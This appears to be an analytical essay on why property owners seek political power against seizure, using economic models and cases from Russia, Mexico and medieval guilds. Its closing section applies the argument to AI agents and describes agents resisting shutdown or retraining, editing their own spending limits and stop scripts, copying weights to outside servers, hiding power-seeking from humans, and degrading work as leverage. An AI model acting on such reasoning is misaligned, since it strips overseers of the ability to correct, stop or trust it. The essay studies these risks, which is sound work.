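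If a seat in parliament costs everyone the same, the owners of large companies will be the first to find it worth buying. We would expect this whether they want the seat for protection or for profit, so finding them in parliament doesn't help us tell the two motives apart.

If the risk of seizure fell to zero, an owner would no longer need power for protection but would have more reason to accumulate wealth. The two motives are therefore separate, but they are related, because protection is worth more when there is more wealth to protect. An owner who says he wants power to protect his wealth, and more wealth because he now has power, may be describing both motives accurately.

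Elites can also give up economic growth to keep power. Acemoglu cites work in which they block new, more efficient technology because it would reduce their future political power. This makes sense if a richer society would leave them less able to keep what they have.

### Elites who buy back lost power

After the Civil War, formerly enslaved men in the South gained the vote. Yet the South kept its large plantations and low wages, and it stayed relatively poor until the middle of the twentieth century. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) argue that this happened because the elite used de facto power to make up for the legal power it had lost. Laws kept workers from moving to better jobs, and intimidation and lynching helped keep Black Southerners from voting.

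In their model, a small elite and a large number of citizens compete for control every year. The elite buys power, for example through bribes, party machines or armed men. The citizens' power varies from year to year, because nobody can predict when so many people will manage to organise, and democracy gives them a fixed advantage, η. The winner sets that year's economic rules and decides whether the next year starts as a democracy. The elite would choose rules that hold down wages, and the citizens would choose a free labour market.

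Citizens could also pay for power, but in the model they don't. If there are 1,000 workers for every landowner, and landowners gain everything workers lose when wages are held down, each landowner gains 1,000 times as much as each worker loses. A landowner might therefore pay a good deal for a slightly better chance of control, but no single worker has enough at stake to do so.

Each member of the elite keeps spending until the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar:

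φ × f × (ΔR + βΔV) = 1.

Here φ is the power that a dollar buys, and f is how much a small increase in power raises the chance of control. ΔR is what a member gains from control this year, and ΔV is how much better off he is starting next year in a dictatorship than in a democracy.

If a dollar buys as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship, the elite spends enough to offset the citizens' advantage completely, and it wins as often as in a dictatorship. Each of its M members spends η/(φM) more in a democracy. For example, if democracy gives the citizens an extra 50 units of power, and an elite of 100 families can buy a unit for a dollar, each family spends 50 cents more. If money buys less power in a democracy, the elite offsets only part of that advantage.

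Patience makes the elite spend more, because some of the benefit of winning comes in later years. Acemoglu and Robinson find this somewhat surprising, since patience leads to better outcomes in many economic models. The result is consistent with the first example, in which the patient owner was the one who preferred power.

A stronger democracy can also make the elite more powerful, up to a point. When η is larger, the elite loses more under democracy, so its members spend more to avoid it and, in the model, win more often. But if η is large enough, they may give up because no worthwhile amount of spending would give them a chance, and democracy then becomes permanent. Even when η is that large, democracy may not become permanent if everyone expects the elite to keep fighting, because the model can allow both outcomes under the same conditions. The risk of seizure has a similar effect, since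 a moderate threat makes people seek power but an overwhelming one can make them stop.

In another version of the model, overthrowing a democracy is harder than influencing its economic policy. The elite may then get its preferred rules even more often in a democracy than in a dictatorship, because it spends so much trying to bring the democracy down. Citizens still keep the democracy if it gives them enough other benefits, such as better public services. Acemoglu and Robinson call this "captured democracy".

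The elite in the main model seeks power for profit, because power lets it pay workers less than a free market would, and not to protect property from seizure. But its decision depends only on the difference between being in and out of control. The same mathematics would therefore describe owners who spend money on politics because citizens would otherwise take their land, with ΔR as the value of what they would lose. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the citizens' preferred rules could be more redistributive. We can therefore infer from an elite's political spending how much it has at stake, but not whether it already owned what it is fighting for.

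### Why the rich may want weak protection for others

Owners who fear seizure could press for honest courts that would protect everyone. Sonin (2002), in *Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights*, explains why the richest may prefer to keep the courts weak. He had in mind Russia's oligarchs of the 1990s, a small group of politically powerful people who took control of much of the country's newly privatised property.

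In Sonin's model, each owner divides his wealth between consumption, production and private protection, which can be a security firm, a lawyer or a corrupt relationship with an official. After everyone has invested, a struggle redistributes the capital. Each owner's share depends on k × s^θ, where k is what he put into production and s is what he spent on protection. The exponent θ measures how badly the state protects property. When θ is zero, the state protects everyone fully and private protection is useless.

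Production and protection are complements, because protection is worth more to an owner with more capital. Every owner therefore spends the same fraction of his wealth on protection, but richer owners spend more in total, which gives them an advantage. When θ is 1, an owner who is twice as rich as another ends up with four times as much capital.

The richer owner can still end up worse off than he would be with full public protection. Suppose two owners have wealth of 100 and 200, and with full public protection each would invest a third of it, giving them capital of about 33 and 67. If θ rises to 1, each puts a quarter into production and another quarter into protection. They start with capital of 25 and 50, and the struggle leaves them with 15 and 60. The richer owner has taken 10 from the poorer one, but his 60 is less than the 67 or so he would have had with full public protection.

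An owner has to be much richer than most others before he gains from weak courts. In Sonin's model, the logarithms of people's wealth are assumed to follow a bell curve. If their standard deviation is 1, only the richest 2.3%, who have more than about 4.5 times the average wealth, prefer incomplete protection. Everyone else wants the state to protect property fully, but protection stays weak if political decisions depend on someone in the richest group. Weak protection then makes the rich richer, and the economy can remain stuck with high inequality and slow growth.

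Sonin also claims that people who value the future more want better public protection. The working paper gives no proof of this, and the equation in its appendix appears to imply the opposite for those rich enough to prefer weak courts. Weak courts reduce their consumption now but increase their capital later, which should appeal most to the patient. If that is right, Sonin's model implies, as Acemoglu and Robinson's does, that a more patient elite is worse for everyone else.

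A very rich owner in Sonin's model benefits from the risk of seizure as long as it falls mainly on other people. He wants a low h for himself and a high h for his neighbours, and private influence can give him both. In an essay on Russia, Sonin writes that the rich there don't need independent courts or efficient bureaucrats, and instead seek political influence to keep wealth flowing to them.

Private influence did not always keep the oligarchs' own property safe, because the weak courts that helped them take from weaker owners also left them exposed to other powerful people. Sonin describes how the Alfa Group bought 40% of the oil company TNK at an auction and then spent two years in court trying to get control of one of TNK's subsidiaries. Meanwhile, the subsidiary's managers sold all of its property, including its licences, to newly created firms.

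The oligarchs' view of the law could change with their political influence. In 1997 several of them fought over a large stake in the telecommunications company Svyazinvest, using newspapers, television and senior officials against each other. During the fight, one side, the UNEXIM group, said it was struggling for the rule of law. Sonin quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who said that the oligarchs demanded the rule of law only as their special influence over Russia's rulers faded. The model would predict this, because an owner who can no longer rely on friends in the Kremlin has much more use for an independent judge.

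## Other ways to protect property, and when seeking power backfires

A seat in parliament is a sensible way to protect property only if no cheaper protection would work and trying to win the seat doesn't provoke a seizure. How much an owner should pay for protection of any kind depends on his patience. With a 5% yearly risk of seizure, property that yields 1 a year is worth 16.8 to the patient owner (β = 0.99). Complete safety would raise its value to 100, so he should be willing to give up as much as 83% of his income for it. The impatient owner (β = 0.8) should give up no more than 17%.

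### Moving property abroad, or hiding it

Moving property abroad puts it beyond the ruler's reach. If the move removes the risk entirely, the patient owner should prefer it to power that cuts the risk to 1%, unless moving costs him more than about half his income. For the impatient owner, the limit is about 4% of his income.

But an owner who moves his money abroad puts it under another government's power. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the European Union, Britain and the United States froze the bank accounts, houses and yachts of many Russian businessmen. Some of them had no safe place left for their property, in Russia or the West.

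Hiding property lets the owner stay at home but makes the property less productive. In Acemoglu's model, when the parameter b is 0.5, citizens who work off the books produce half as much as they would in the open. A hidden workshop also has to stay small, and its owner can't easily take a customer to court or use the building as security for a loan.

Neither method works for a gold mine. The owner can send the profits abroad but cannot move the ore. The ore is like the natural resources in Acemoglu's model, which the ruler can always tax.

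### Being hard to replace

A ruler gains less from seizing a business that only its owner knows how to run. In the earlier example, a ruler with a 20% yearly chance of losing office needed a tax of 0.28 to keep his word, but the citizens would pay at most 0.20. If the seized property were worth only 70% as much to him as to its owner, a tax of 0.196 would be enough, and the citizens could trust him.

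Mexico's bankers had some protection of this kind. During the civil war that began in 1913, the side that eventually won shut down two-thirds of the country's banks and took the coin reserves of several important ones (Wasserman 2005, *It's Not Personal ... It's Strictly Business*). Yet some of these bankers were back in business in the 1920s. *The Politics of Property Rights* (Haber, Razo and Maurer 2003) explains that the new governments needed credit to restore order, so they let the bankers write the laws on who could open a bank.

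The bankers' skills were valuable to a government that hoped to borrow for years, but not to an army that needed cash at once. Being hard to replace, like a ruler's concern for his reputation, therefore protects an owner least in a crisis. It also helps the owner's career more than it protects the property he already has.

### Merchants who leave together

Foreign merchants in medieval Europe could expect little military help from home, but they could refuse to come back. Suppose a merchant brings goods worth 100 to a port every year and pays a tax of 5. If the ruler's β is 0.9, the merchant's future taxes are worth only 45 to the ruler, so he gains by seizing the goods. If he expects two other merchants who pay the same tax to stay away as well, he would lose 135 by seizing the goods and is better off leaving them alone.

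Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argue in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that merchant guilds arose to make this threat believable. A later book chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, explains that merchants needed an organisation for this because a ruler could rob one group and spare the rest, news travelled slowly, and merchants often disagreed about who had broken an agreement.

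Merchants also have a reason to break a boycott. When most merchants stay away, goods become scarce and the ruler earns more from anyone who still comes. If the tax from one merchant rises from 5 to 15, his future taxes are worth 135, and the ruler has good reason to protect him. A boycott is therefore likely to collapse unless someone punishes the merchants who break it.

German merchants in Bruges had trouble acting as a group for decades. In 1280 they left the city along with most of the other foreign traders, and returned two years later with a new agreement. Bruges then respected the rights of the Italians and Spaniards but ignored those of the Germans, whose local office had no authority over merchants back in Germany. In 1284 several German towns began a boycott of Norway. When Bremen refused to join, the other towns shut its merchants out of all the German trading offices abroad.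 After that the Germans could act as a group. They boycotted Bruges on their own from 1307 to 1309, and this time the city kept its agreements. When they boycotted it again in 1358, Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to break the boycott, but Cologne refused, and Bruges gave in two years later.

Even a successful boycott can win only another promise. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Four years later he promised to compensate them and treat them well. Genoese merchants flocked back, but they were robbed again. Many died, and they lost goods worth 200,000 lire.

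Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, reject this whole account of the guilds. They point out that most guilds were associations of local traders who paid their own ruler for a monopoly. Large trading centres typically had half a dozen foreign guilds, which fought one another over privileges, so they were unlikely to unite when a ruler mistreated one of them. The events in Bruges suggest a boycott could work, but Dessí and Ogilvie give good reasons to think it seldom did.

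Guilds that did manage a boycott also relied on political power. Many had exclusive trading rights in their home towns, so a merchant who broke a boycott could lose his living there. In some German and Italian towns the guild was virtually the same body as the town government. These merchants used power at home to protect their property abroad. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) argues that a guild needed only to limit its membership and did not have to punish its own members. If that is right, power at home mattered less.

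### When escape makes the ruler less trustworthy

Being able to leave easily can make owners less safe, because it limits the tax a ruler can collect from them and so what he loses if they stay away. The merchant in the example pays a tax of 5 only because this port is worth at least 5 more to him than the next best one. If a rival port opens nearby and the difference falls to 2, he will pay no more than 2. His future taxes are then worth 18 to the ruler instead of 45, so six merchants would have to stay away, instead of three, to make robbing one of them a mistake.

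This is the same effect as in Acemoglu's model, where a better way to produce off the books weakens the ruler's promise. But all the citizens in the model can escape equally well. In a real country, the owners of farms and mines can't escape as easily, and they would be left with a ruler who collects little from everyone else and so has less reason to care what they think of him. Their property might therefore become less safe when other people move money abroad.

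### Courts in other countries

Many investment treaties let foreign investors take a government to international arbitration. The largest award under such a treaty went to the former majority shareholders of Yukos, a Russian oil company that the state broke up after arresting its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky. In July 2014 a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay them about US$50 billion. Russia didn't pay, and the shareholders spent the next decade defending the award in Dutch courts and looking for Russian state property abroad to claim.

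They could bring the case only because they held their shares through companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man. An ordinary Russian owner who held his company directly would have had to sue in Russia. The arbitrators also could not return the oil fields. A treaty may still deter a government that has substantial assets abroad or wants new investors, but it can do little to restrain one that no longer cares about either.

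### Giving the powerful a share of the profits

Porfirio Díaz, who ruled Mexico for most of the years from 1876 to 1911, came to power in a country where no court or parliament could restrain the government. According to the economic historians Haber, Razo and Maurer, whose account Wasserman summarises, he protected the property of only a chosen group of owners and gave people who could make trouble for him a share of those owners' profits. The historians call this "vertical political integration".

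The banks are the clearest example. Díaz's government let the leading financiers write their own rules, and in return it got a line of credit from the largest bank. State governors, the most important of whom was Luis Terrazas of Chihuahua, objected when an 1884 law threatened the banks they and their friends owned. An 1897 law let each governor award one bank charter in his state, and it always went to his political allies. If Díaz had then plundered the banks, he would have taken money from the regional leaders best able to start a revolt.

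This protection can be worth buying even when it is expensive. If a governor's support cuts the risk of seizure from 5% to 1%, the patient owner should be willing to give him up to two-thirds of the income, and the impatient owner up to 13%. Other people bear some of the cost, because the profits came partly from keeping competitors out.

The arrangement lasted only as long as the partners had power. The revolution removed Díaz and the governors, and the armies that followed had no stake in the old banks. In the 1920s the new rulers rebuilt the system with different partners. The new central bank lent to leading politicians, including Presidents Obregón and Calles. In manufacturing, a trade union federation defended the owners' privileges in return for higher wages and job security. The government tolerated this because it needed the union's help against armed rebels and in rigged elections.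 Calles stopped paying foreign creditors, who had no such partner.

### Do owners of land and mines seek power more?

Most of these alternatives protect money and trade goods better than land, so we would expect owners of farms and mines to have more reason to seek power. Suppose two owners each face a 5% yearly risk of seizure, which power would cut to 1%. One would lose everything in a seizure, while the other could get 80% of his property out in time. Power would reduce the first owner's expected yearly loss from 5% of his property to 1%, and the second's from 1% to 0.2%.

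| Patience (β) | Gain from power if the owner can save nothing | Gain from power if he can save 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 33.4 | 33.2 |

The prediction holds for owners of ordinary patience, who gain about three or four times as much from power if they can save none of their property from seizure. The difference almost disappears for a very patient owner. He plans so far ahead that removing even a small remaining risk is worth a great deal to him, so being able to move most of his property barely reduces his interest in power. His interest would fall substantially only if he could save nearly all of it.

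The historical evidence is mixed. Landowners filled the English Parliament, and Zimbabwe's white farmers had a constitutional veto. But land was the main form of wealth in both groups, so we can't tell whether they wanted power because their property couldn't move. Medieval merchants owned some of the most mobile property of their time, yet ran many of their home towns.

Mexico's landowners had property they could not move, but they mostly paid other people to protect it. Before the revolution they relied on local political bosses, and afterwards on revolutionary generals who took a share of the income. This worked until the 1930s, when President Lázaro Cárdenas broke up many of the large estates. A better test of whether immovable property leads owners to run for office would compare equally rich owners in the same country, some with mines and others with money in the bank.

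### Why a ruler may strike first

Seeking power can also increase the danger. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains why one side may attack another that is about to become stronger, even when both know that fighting is wasteful. He writes mainly about wars between states but finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars.

Suppose a ruler and an owner are in dispute over an income of 1 a year. Both have a discount factor (β) of 0.9, so the whole income is worth 10. A fight would destroy a fifth of it for good, and the winner would keep the rest. The owner has a 20% chance of winning today. Next year he will take office, and his chance will rise to 60%.

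If the ruler attacks now, he can expect 80% of 8, which is 6.4. If he waits, he can take at most all of this year's income. From next year the owner will insist on 0.48 a year, because the owner could expect that much from a fight, leaving the ruler 0.52. Waiting is therefore worth at most 5.68 to the ruler, so he attacks.

Both could do better by making a deal. The owner can expect only 1.6 from the fight, so he would promise the ruler 0.7 a year for ever and keep 0.3 for himself. But the ruler knows that the owner can demand 0.48 once he is in office, so here the owner is the one who can't make a credible promise. Similarly, a businessman who only wants to protect what he has may be unable to prove this to the president.

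If d is the share of the income that a fight destroys and Δ is the rise in the owner's chance of winning, a very patient ruler attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

When d is 0.2, he attacks if the owner's chance is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. The less income an attack would destroy, the smaller the rise that provokes it. If arresting the owner and taking over his company would destroy only 5% of its income, a rise of just over 5 points is enough.

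The speed at which power shifts also matters. Powell describes a model by the political scientist James Fearon in which each piece of territory that one state gives up makes the other a little stronger. The two states never fight, because each demand is just small enough that the state giving up territory would do no better by fighting. They may fight if a single concession would make the other state much stronger, for example because it includes a mountain pass. An owner who makes friends with one official at a time may therefore be safer than one who tries to win a majority in parliament at the next election.

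An owner who expects the ruler to strike first has good reason not to seek power. Monteiro, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, summarises work with Alexandre Debs on a similar problem between states. In their model, a state that would provoke an attack by arming is deterred if its rivals can see exactly what it does, so preventive war happens only when rivals are uncertain about what it is doing. If the same holds for owners, open bids for power would be rare where rulers are ruthless, and rulers would mostly act on suspicion and may attack some people who had no political plans.

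### Allies who remove one another

An owner who joins the ruling group still has to fear the other members. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2007), in *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies*, study groups whose members can't make binding promises to one another. Any faction strong enough can throw out the rest and divide the proceeds among fewer people.

If the side with more than half the power always wins, two allies of unequal strength can't trust each other, because the stronger will remove the weaker as soon as they are alone. This makes a group of three stable, as long as no member is stronger than the other two together. Any two could remove the third, but the weaker of them would be removed next, so he refuses to take part.

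Suppose three politicians have power of 3, 4 and 5, and an owner joins them with power of 2. In the model, members share the proceeds in proportion to their power, so they want the weakest allies who can still win. The owner and the politicians with 3 and 4 therefore remove the one with 5. If the owner had built up his power to 6 before joining, the three politicians would have removed him instead. He would be safe again only if he had more than 12, enough to defeat all three together.

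So more power can make an owner less safe, at least over part of the range of power. An owner can't easily stop at the right amount, because his safety depends on how strong everyone else is, and that changes. In *Guarding the Guardians*, by contrast, nobody is stronger than anyone else, so an individual can't become so powerful that he is less safe.

### Russian owners who lost their companies

In 2003 Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man. He gave money to several opposition parties, and Yukos lobbied hard in parliament over oil taxes. Russian businessmen widely believed that President Putin had offered in 2000 to let them keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. Police arrested Khodorkovsky on 25 October 2003, six weeks before a parliamentary election. The state then charged Yukos with billions of dollars in unpaid taxes and auctioned its main production company, which ended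 up with the state oil company Rosneft. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

The case looks like the preventive attack in Powell's model, because the state moved just before an election that might have made Khodorkovsky stronger. But the motive may also have been financial, since oil prices were rising and Yukos was extremely valuable. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the company's rights, but it did not find enough proof that the state had acted for political reasons. Khodorkovsky's politics may have put him in danger, or they may have made him an easier target for officials who wanted the oil.

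The seizures since 2022 work differently. Russian law bars many officials and legislators from running a business, and prosecutors now argue that if a company's owner broke this rule, the company is the product of corruption and the state can take it without paying. In 2024 a court in Chelyabinsk transferred Makfa, one of Russia's largest pasta makers, to the state. Its owners included Mikhail Yurevich, a former governor of the region, and Vadim Belousov, a former member of the national parliament. In July 2025 another court there ordered the seizure of a controlling stake in the gold producer Yuzhuralzoloto from Konstantin Strukov, who was deputy speaker of the regional legislature.

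Neither Yurevich nor Strukov was challenging the Kremlin when he lost his company. Prosecutors based their legal argument on the political offices the two men had held. Yurevich had left office as governor in 2014, ten years before the court took Makfa. In October 2024 Russia's Constitutional Court ruled that the usual time limits do not apply to such anti-corruption claims.

An office can therefore protect an owner while he holds it but expose him for the rest of his life. Suppose the patient owner faces a 5% risk without office. A seat would cut the risk to 1% for ten years, but afterwards it would rise to 10% because he had once held the seat. Even if the seat cost him nothing, his property would be worth about 16.7, slightly less than the 16.8 it would be worth if he had never run. The impatient owner would still gain from holding the seat, because he gives little weight to a danger so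 far away.

The Moscow law firm NSP estimated that the Russian state seized assets worth about 3.9 trillion roubles (roughly US$50 billion) in the three years to mid-2025. This total covers several kinds of case, including the seizure of foreign companies' property, and only part of it involved owners who had held office. In early 2024 prosecutors took a large ferroalloy producer in Chelyabinsk, arguing that its privatisation in the 1990s had been illegal. An owner who had stayed out of politics was not safe either. To know whether holding office raised the risk, we would need to compare how often officeholders lost their companies with how often similar owners who never held office did.

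### The odds that justify a bid for power

A successful bid for power raises the value of an owner's property, V, by lowering the risk of seizure. If he would lose everything by failing, he should bid only when his chance of success is at least V at the present risk divided by V at the lower risk. When success cuts the risk from 5% to 1%, V rises from 16.8 to 50.3 for the patient owner, so he needs a chance of about 33%. For the impatient owner, V rises only from 4.17 to 4.81, so he needs about 87%.

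| Patience (β) | Chance of success needed if the present risk is 5% | Chance of success needed if the present risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 87% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 61% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 33% | 4% |

Both columns assume that success cuts the risk to 1% and that the owner cares only about the average outcome. Most people fear ruin more than an average reflects, especially if failure also means prison, so they would need better odds. An owner who already has enough money abroad to live on can accept worse odds.

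For an owner with ordinary patience who faces a 5% risk of seizure, a bid for power is worthwhile only if it is more likely to succeed than to fail. Few owners who challenge an established ruler can expect those odds, which may be why so many prefer bank accounts abroad or friends in the government.

Owners in great danger have less reason to pay a large sum for power, because they will probably lose their property soon anyway. But in the second column, an owner who bids for power and fails loses his property. There, the same danger makes a bid more attractive, because he is risking something he already expects to lose. A patient owner with a 50% risk of seizure should try even if he has only one chance in twenty of succeeding. A ruler who understands this has more reason to fear the owners he has threatened, and more reason to strike before they act.

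## Whether the argument carries over to AI agents

A company may give an AI agent a budget, a cloud computing account and a task that takes several days, and it can take back all three whenever it likes. None of the five premises requires a human owner, so the agent could in principle have the same reason as a mine owner to want a say over the rules. Economists say an agent "prefers" an outcome if its choices tend to bring that outcome about, and in this sense an agent can have preferences whether or not it feels anything.

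### Power as a means to almost any goal

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. An agent that makes paperclips and one that looks for new medicines would both do better with more money and computing power, and neither would achieve much if someone switched it off. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney credits the idea mainly to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and quotes Joseph Carlsmith's standard argument that power is "extremely useful to accomplishing objectives". An agent with objectives its designers did not intend will therefore generally have a reason to gain power and keep it.

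The argument from seizure overlaps with this one, since self-preservation also means avoiding a loss, but the two lead to different predictions. If more resources are useful for almost any goal, an agent should seek them even when nobody threatens to take what it has. If the agent fears seizure, it should seek influence over the rules even when it already has all the resources it can use, and it should stop seeking that influence once the risk is gone. The argument from seizure also explains why a promise from humans might not satisfy the agent.

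Tarsney asks how much anyone can prove about power-seeking without knowing an agent's goals. He measures power by the range of "lotteries" an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He imagines goals drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly does, practically every such agent will choose it. Survival usually widens the range too, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could have had much the same one by surviving and doing nothing.

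Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. His counterexample has four possible outcomes and compares a position that is better for avoiding an outcome with one that is better for obtaining one. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, which leaves the others at a sixth each.

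| | Chance of a good outcome if it can rule one out | Chance of a good outcome if it can favour one |
|---|---|---|
| Agent satisfied with every outcome but one | 100% | 83% |
| Agent satisfied with only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

The first agent, which Tarsney calls "easy to please", chooses the power to prevent the worst outcome. An AI agent with modest aims may therefore still be harmful. If it already has nearly everything its goal requires, the main benefit of more power may be security.

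Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts the most about agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict very little in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. The same is true of the protective motive, because near-absolute power would free an agent from having to trust anyone, but a little more influence would leave it dependent on people it still can't trust.

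### What an AI agent could lose

An AI agent can control resources it doesn't own, so "property" here has to mean anything that the agent can use for its goal and that humans can take away.

| What the agent uses | How humans can take it away | How this differs from seizing a mine |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The account holder cancels the agent's access | The money already belongs to someone else |
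| Computing power | The provider or developer cuts the agent's allowance | The agent may carry on, but more slowly |
| Weights, the numbers a model learned in training that determine its behaviour | The developer deletes or retrains the model | The agent may keep running with different goals |
| Permission to run | The operator stops the program | Another copy may finish the task |

Retraining has no close counterpart in the history of property. The Kyrgyz government took Centerra's mine but did not change what Centerra's shareholders wanted. An agent that expects to be retrained could have a reason to resist even if it would keep all its money, because the retrained agent might spend that money on different goals.

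Being shut down can matter much less to an AI agent than death does to a person. If an identical copy takes over with the same instructions and budget, the first agent's goal may be just as likely to be achieved.

### Who holds legal title today

In the United States, AI agents own no property. Only legal persons can sign contracts or file lawsuits, as Gervais and Nay (2023) explain in *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law*, and current law does not treat AI systems as legal persons. The money an agent spends therefore belongs to a human or an organisation such as a company.

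Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have also passed laws to prevent AI systems from gaining legal personhood. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for artificial intelligence, as well as for weather, plants and bodies of water. Tennessee's bill, which passed the state's House by 93 votes to 2, excludes AI systems from the legal definitions of "human being," "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

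AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts similar bills in 12 states since 2022. It points out that the bills change little for now, since AI systems had no rights to lose, and that they mainly stop judges from recognising such rights later.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. The bill would attribute everything an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". Three different companies could fill those roles, so people could still dispute who owns an agent's earnings. The bill would also bar AI systems from serving as directors or managers of companies. Ohio was not among the four states with such a law at the start of September 2026.

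An AI agent might control property through a company. Gervais and Nay note that some states allow a limited liability company with no human member, for example after all the partners have died, and that an AI could run one. One permissive state might be enough, because a company formed there could operate in the others.

Delaware may go further with a draft law that would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company", which would have an AI agent as its manager and need no directors or employees. The company could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). A human or another company would supply the capital as its "member". Delaware's legislature could take up the draft when it returns in January 2027.

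The Philadelphia public broadcaster WHYY describes the proposal slightly differently in *‘Not putting brakes on’*, where the agent itself could own assets. This affects the risk of seizure because if the company owns the assets, whoever controls the company might replace the agent and keep them. The law would also expire 36 months after enactment unless the state extended it, so an agent that relied on it would have protection with an end date, as Zimbabwe's white farmers did.

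### Does its goal reach far enough ahead?

The first premise is that the owner cares about keeping the property over time. The value of protection depends heavily on how patient the owner is. Many agents have no use for a budget once their task is done, so losing it afterward would not harm them.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and at each step there is a 1% chance that someone takes away the agent's budget. The agent then has about an 82% chance of finishing. If it could halve the risk at each step by gaining influence over whoever controls the budget, its chance would rise to about 90%. But finishing in 10 steps would also raise it to about 90%, without the agent having to influence anybody. A family that wants to keep its land for generations can't shorten the time it is at risk in this way.

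So the protective motive should be weak in an agent that books flights and stronger in one that must run a factory for years or maximise profits indefinitely. An agent could also have long-range goals that its designers did not intend. Tarsney warns that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals. But he doesn't claim that real agents will have random goals, and developers may be able to train agents that care only about their assigned task.

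Even a far-sighted agent may not need to control resources itself. An agent whose only goal is to find a malaria vaccine loses nothing if its budget goes to a better laboratory with the same aim, whereas a landowner who wants his own family to live well is worse off if an equally good farmer takes his land. For such an agent, h should include only the chance that resources go to people or agents with other aims. That chance could be much smaller than the chance of being switched off, but it could also be larger if the developer plans to keep the agent running and retrain it to pursue a different goal.

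### Can humans bind themselves to an AI?

An AI agent can't sue anyone, whereas Centerra could take Kyrgyzstan to arbitration. If a developer promises not to delete an agent and then deletes it, the developer hasn't broken a contract with the agent. In this respect, the second premise applies more strongly to AI agents than to most human owners.

Humans can still make binding promises to one another about an AI. A developer could sign a contract with a charity to keep a model's weights in storage, and the charity could sue if the developer deleted them. Some promises are also credible because they are cheap to keep. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Storage costs little, so Anthropic would save little by breaking that promise. But it did not promise to keep every model running,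 which would cost far more.

Reputation might help too, because new models learn from text that describes how companies treated earlier ones. The citizens in Acemoglu's model can punish a broken promise, and an agent could do the same by doing worse work for the developer. But a developer that noticed the drop in quality could retrain or replace the agent, so the threat is much weaker than a strike by farmers.

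### Influence without an office

An AI agent can't vote or stand for parliament, so any political power it gains must be de facto. It might persuade officials, pay people to lobby for it, or become so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. AI Frontiers warns that legal rights could help an AI accumulate wealth and political power, and that a company could copy one agent to create huge numbers of digital voters. But AI Frontiers adds that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate power without any legal status.

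For most agents, the rules that matter are much narrower than statutes, such as a spending limit, a list of permitted websites, and the script that stops the program. If a developer carelessly lets an agent edit the files that contain these rules, the agent can change them in seconds, whereas a Chinese businessman may have to spend $300,000 on a political seat. An operator who notices the change can undo it almost as quickly.

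An agent might also protect itself by copying its weights to a server outside the developer's control, much as owners move money abroad. The copy would then depend on whoever owned the new server, and capital flight has the same weakness. Someone would also have to keep paying for the computing power.

Any of these attempts could provoke the humans to act first, as the ruler does in Powell's model. If humans lose 1% of an agent's output by stopping it and starting a fresh copy, a rise of just over one percentage point in the agent's chance of winning a fight is enough to make very patient humans attack. An agent that foresaw this would have a strong reason not to seek power if humans could see what it was doing. If they couldn't, it would have a reason to hide the attempt until they could no longer stop it without a large loss.

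More resources might protect an agent as effectively as influence would. With enough money, it could rent computers from several providers, so no single provider could shut it down. But an agent with a large balance and accounts in several countries would attract attention, and its operators might cut it off sooner as a result. So for an agent too, wealth could either replace influence or increase the need for it.

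### An AI that can't trust its own helpers

An AI may also decline to seek power because it would need help from other AIs that it could not control. The economist Joshua Gans makes this argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), using a model of a "jungle" in which anyone can take everything that weaker people own. Each person has a strength, s, from 0 for the weakest human to 1 for the strongest. Gans then adds an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which starts with no strength.

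First, Gans lets the AI buy strength directly. It keeps buying as long as a little more strength lets it take resources worth more than the strength costs. Suppose, as an invented example, that humans own 1 unit of resources, spread evenly. If strength s costs s²/2, every increase gains the AI more than it costs, so the AI takes everything. If strength costs s², the AI stops when s is 0.5, having taken half of the resources and spent a quarter of a unit on strength.

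Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires one that specialises in accumulating power. This specialist would have its own goal, want more resources than the paperclip AI holds, and be stronger, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources too. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the specialist on, because it would rather make some paperclips than none. It will still switch on AIs that only do research, since they have no power to take its resources.

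In this outcome, AIs get resources only through voluntary trade, and the paperclip AI makes humans no worse off. Again, the reason is that a promise isn't credible, here the specialist's promise to hand over what it seizes.

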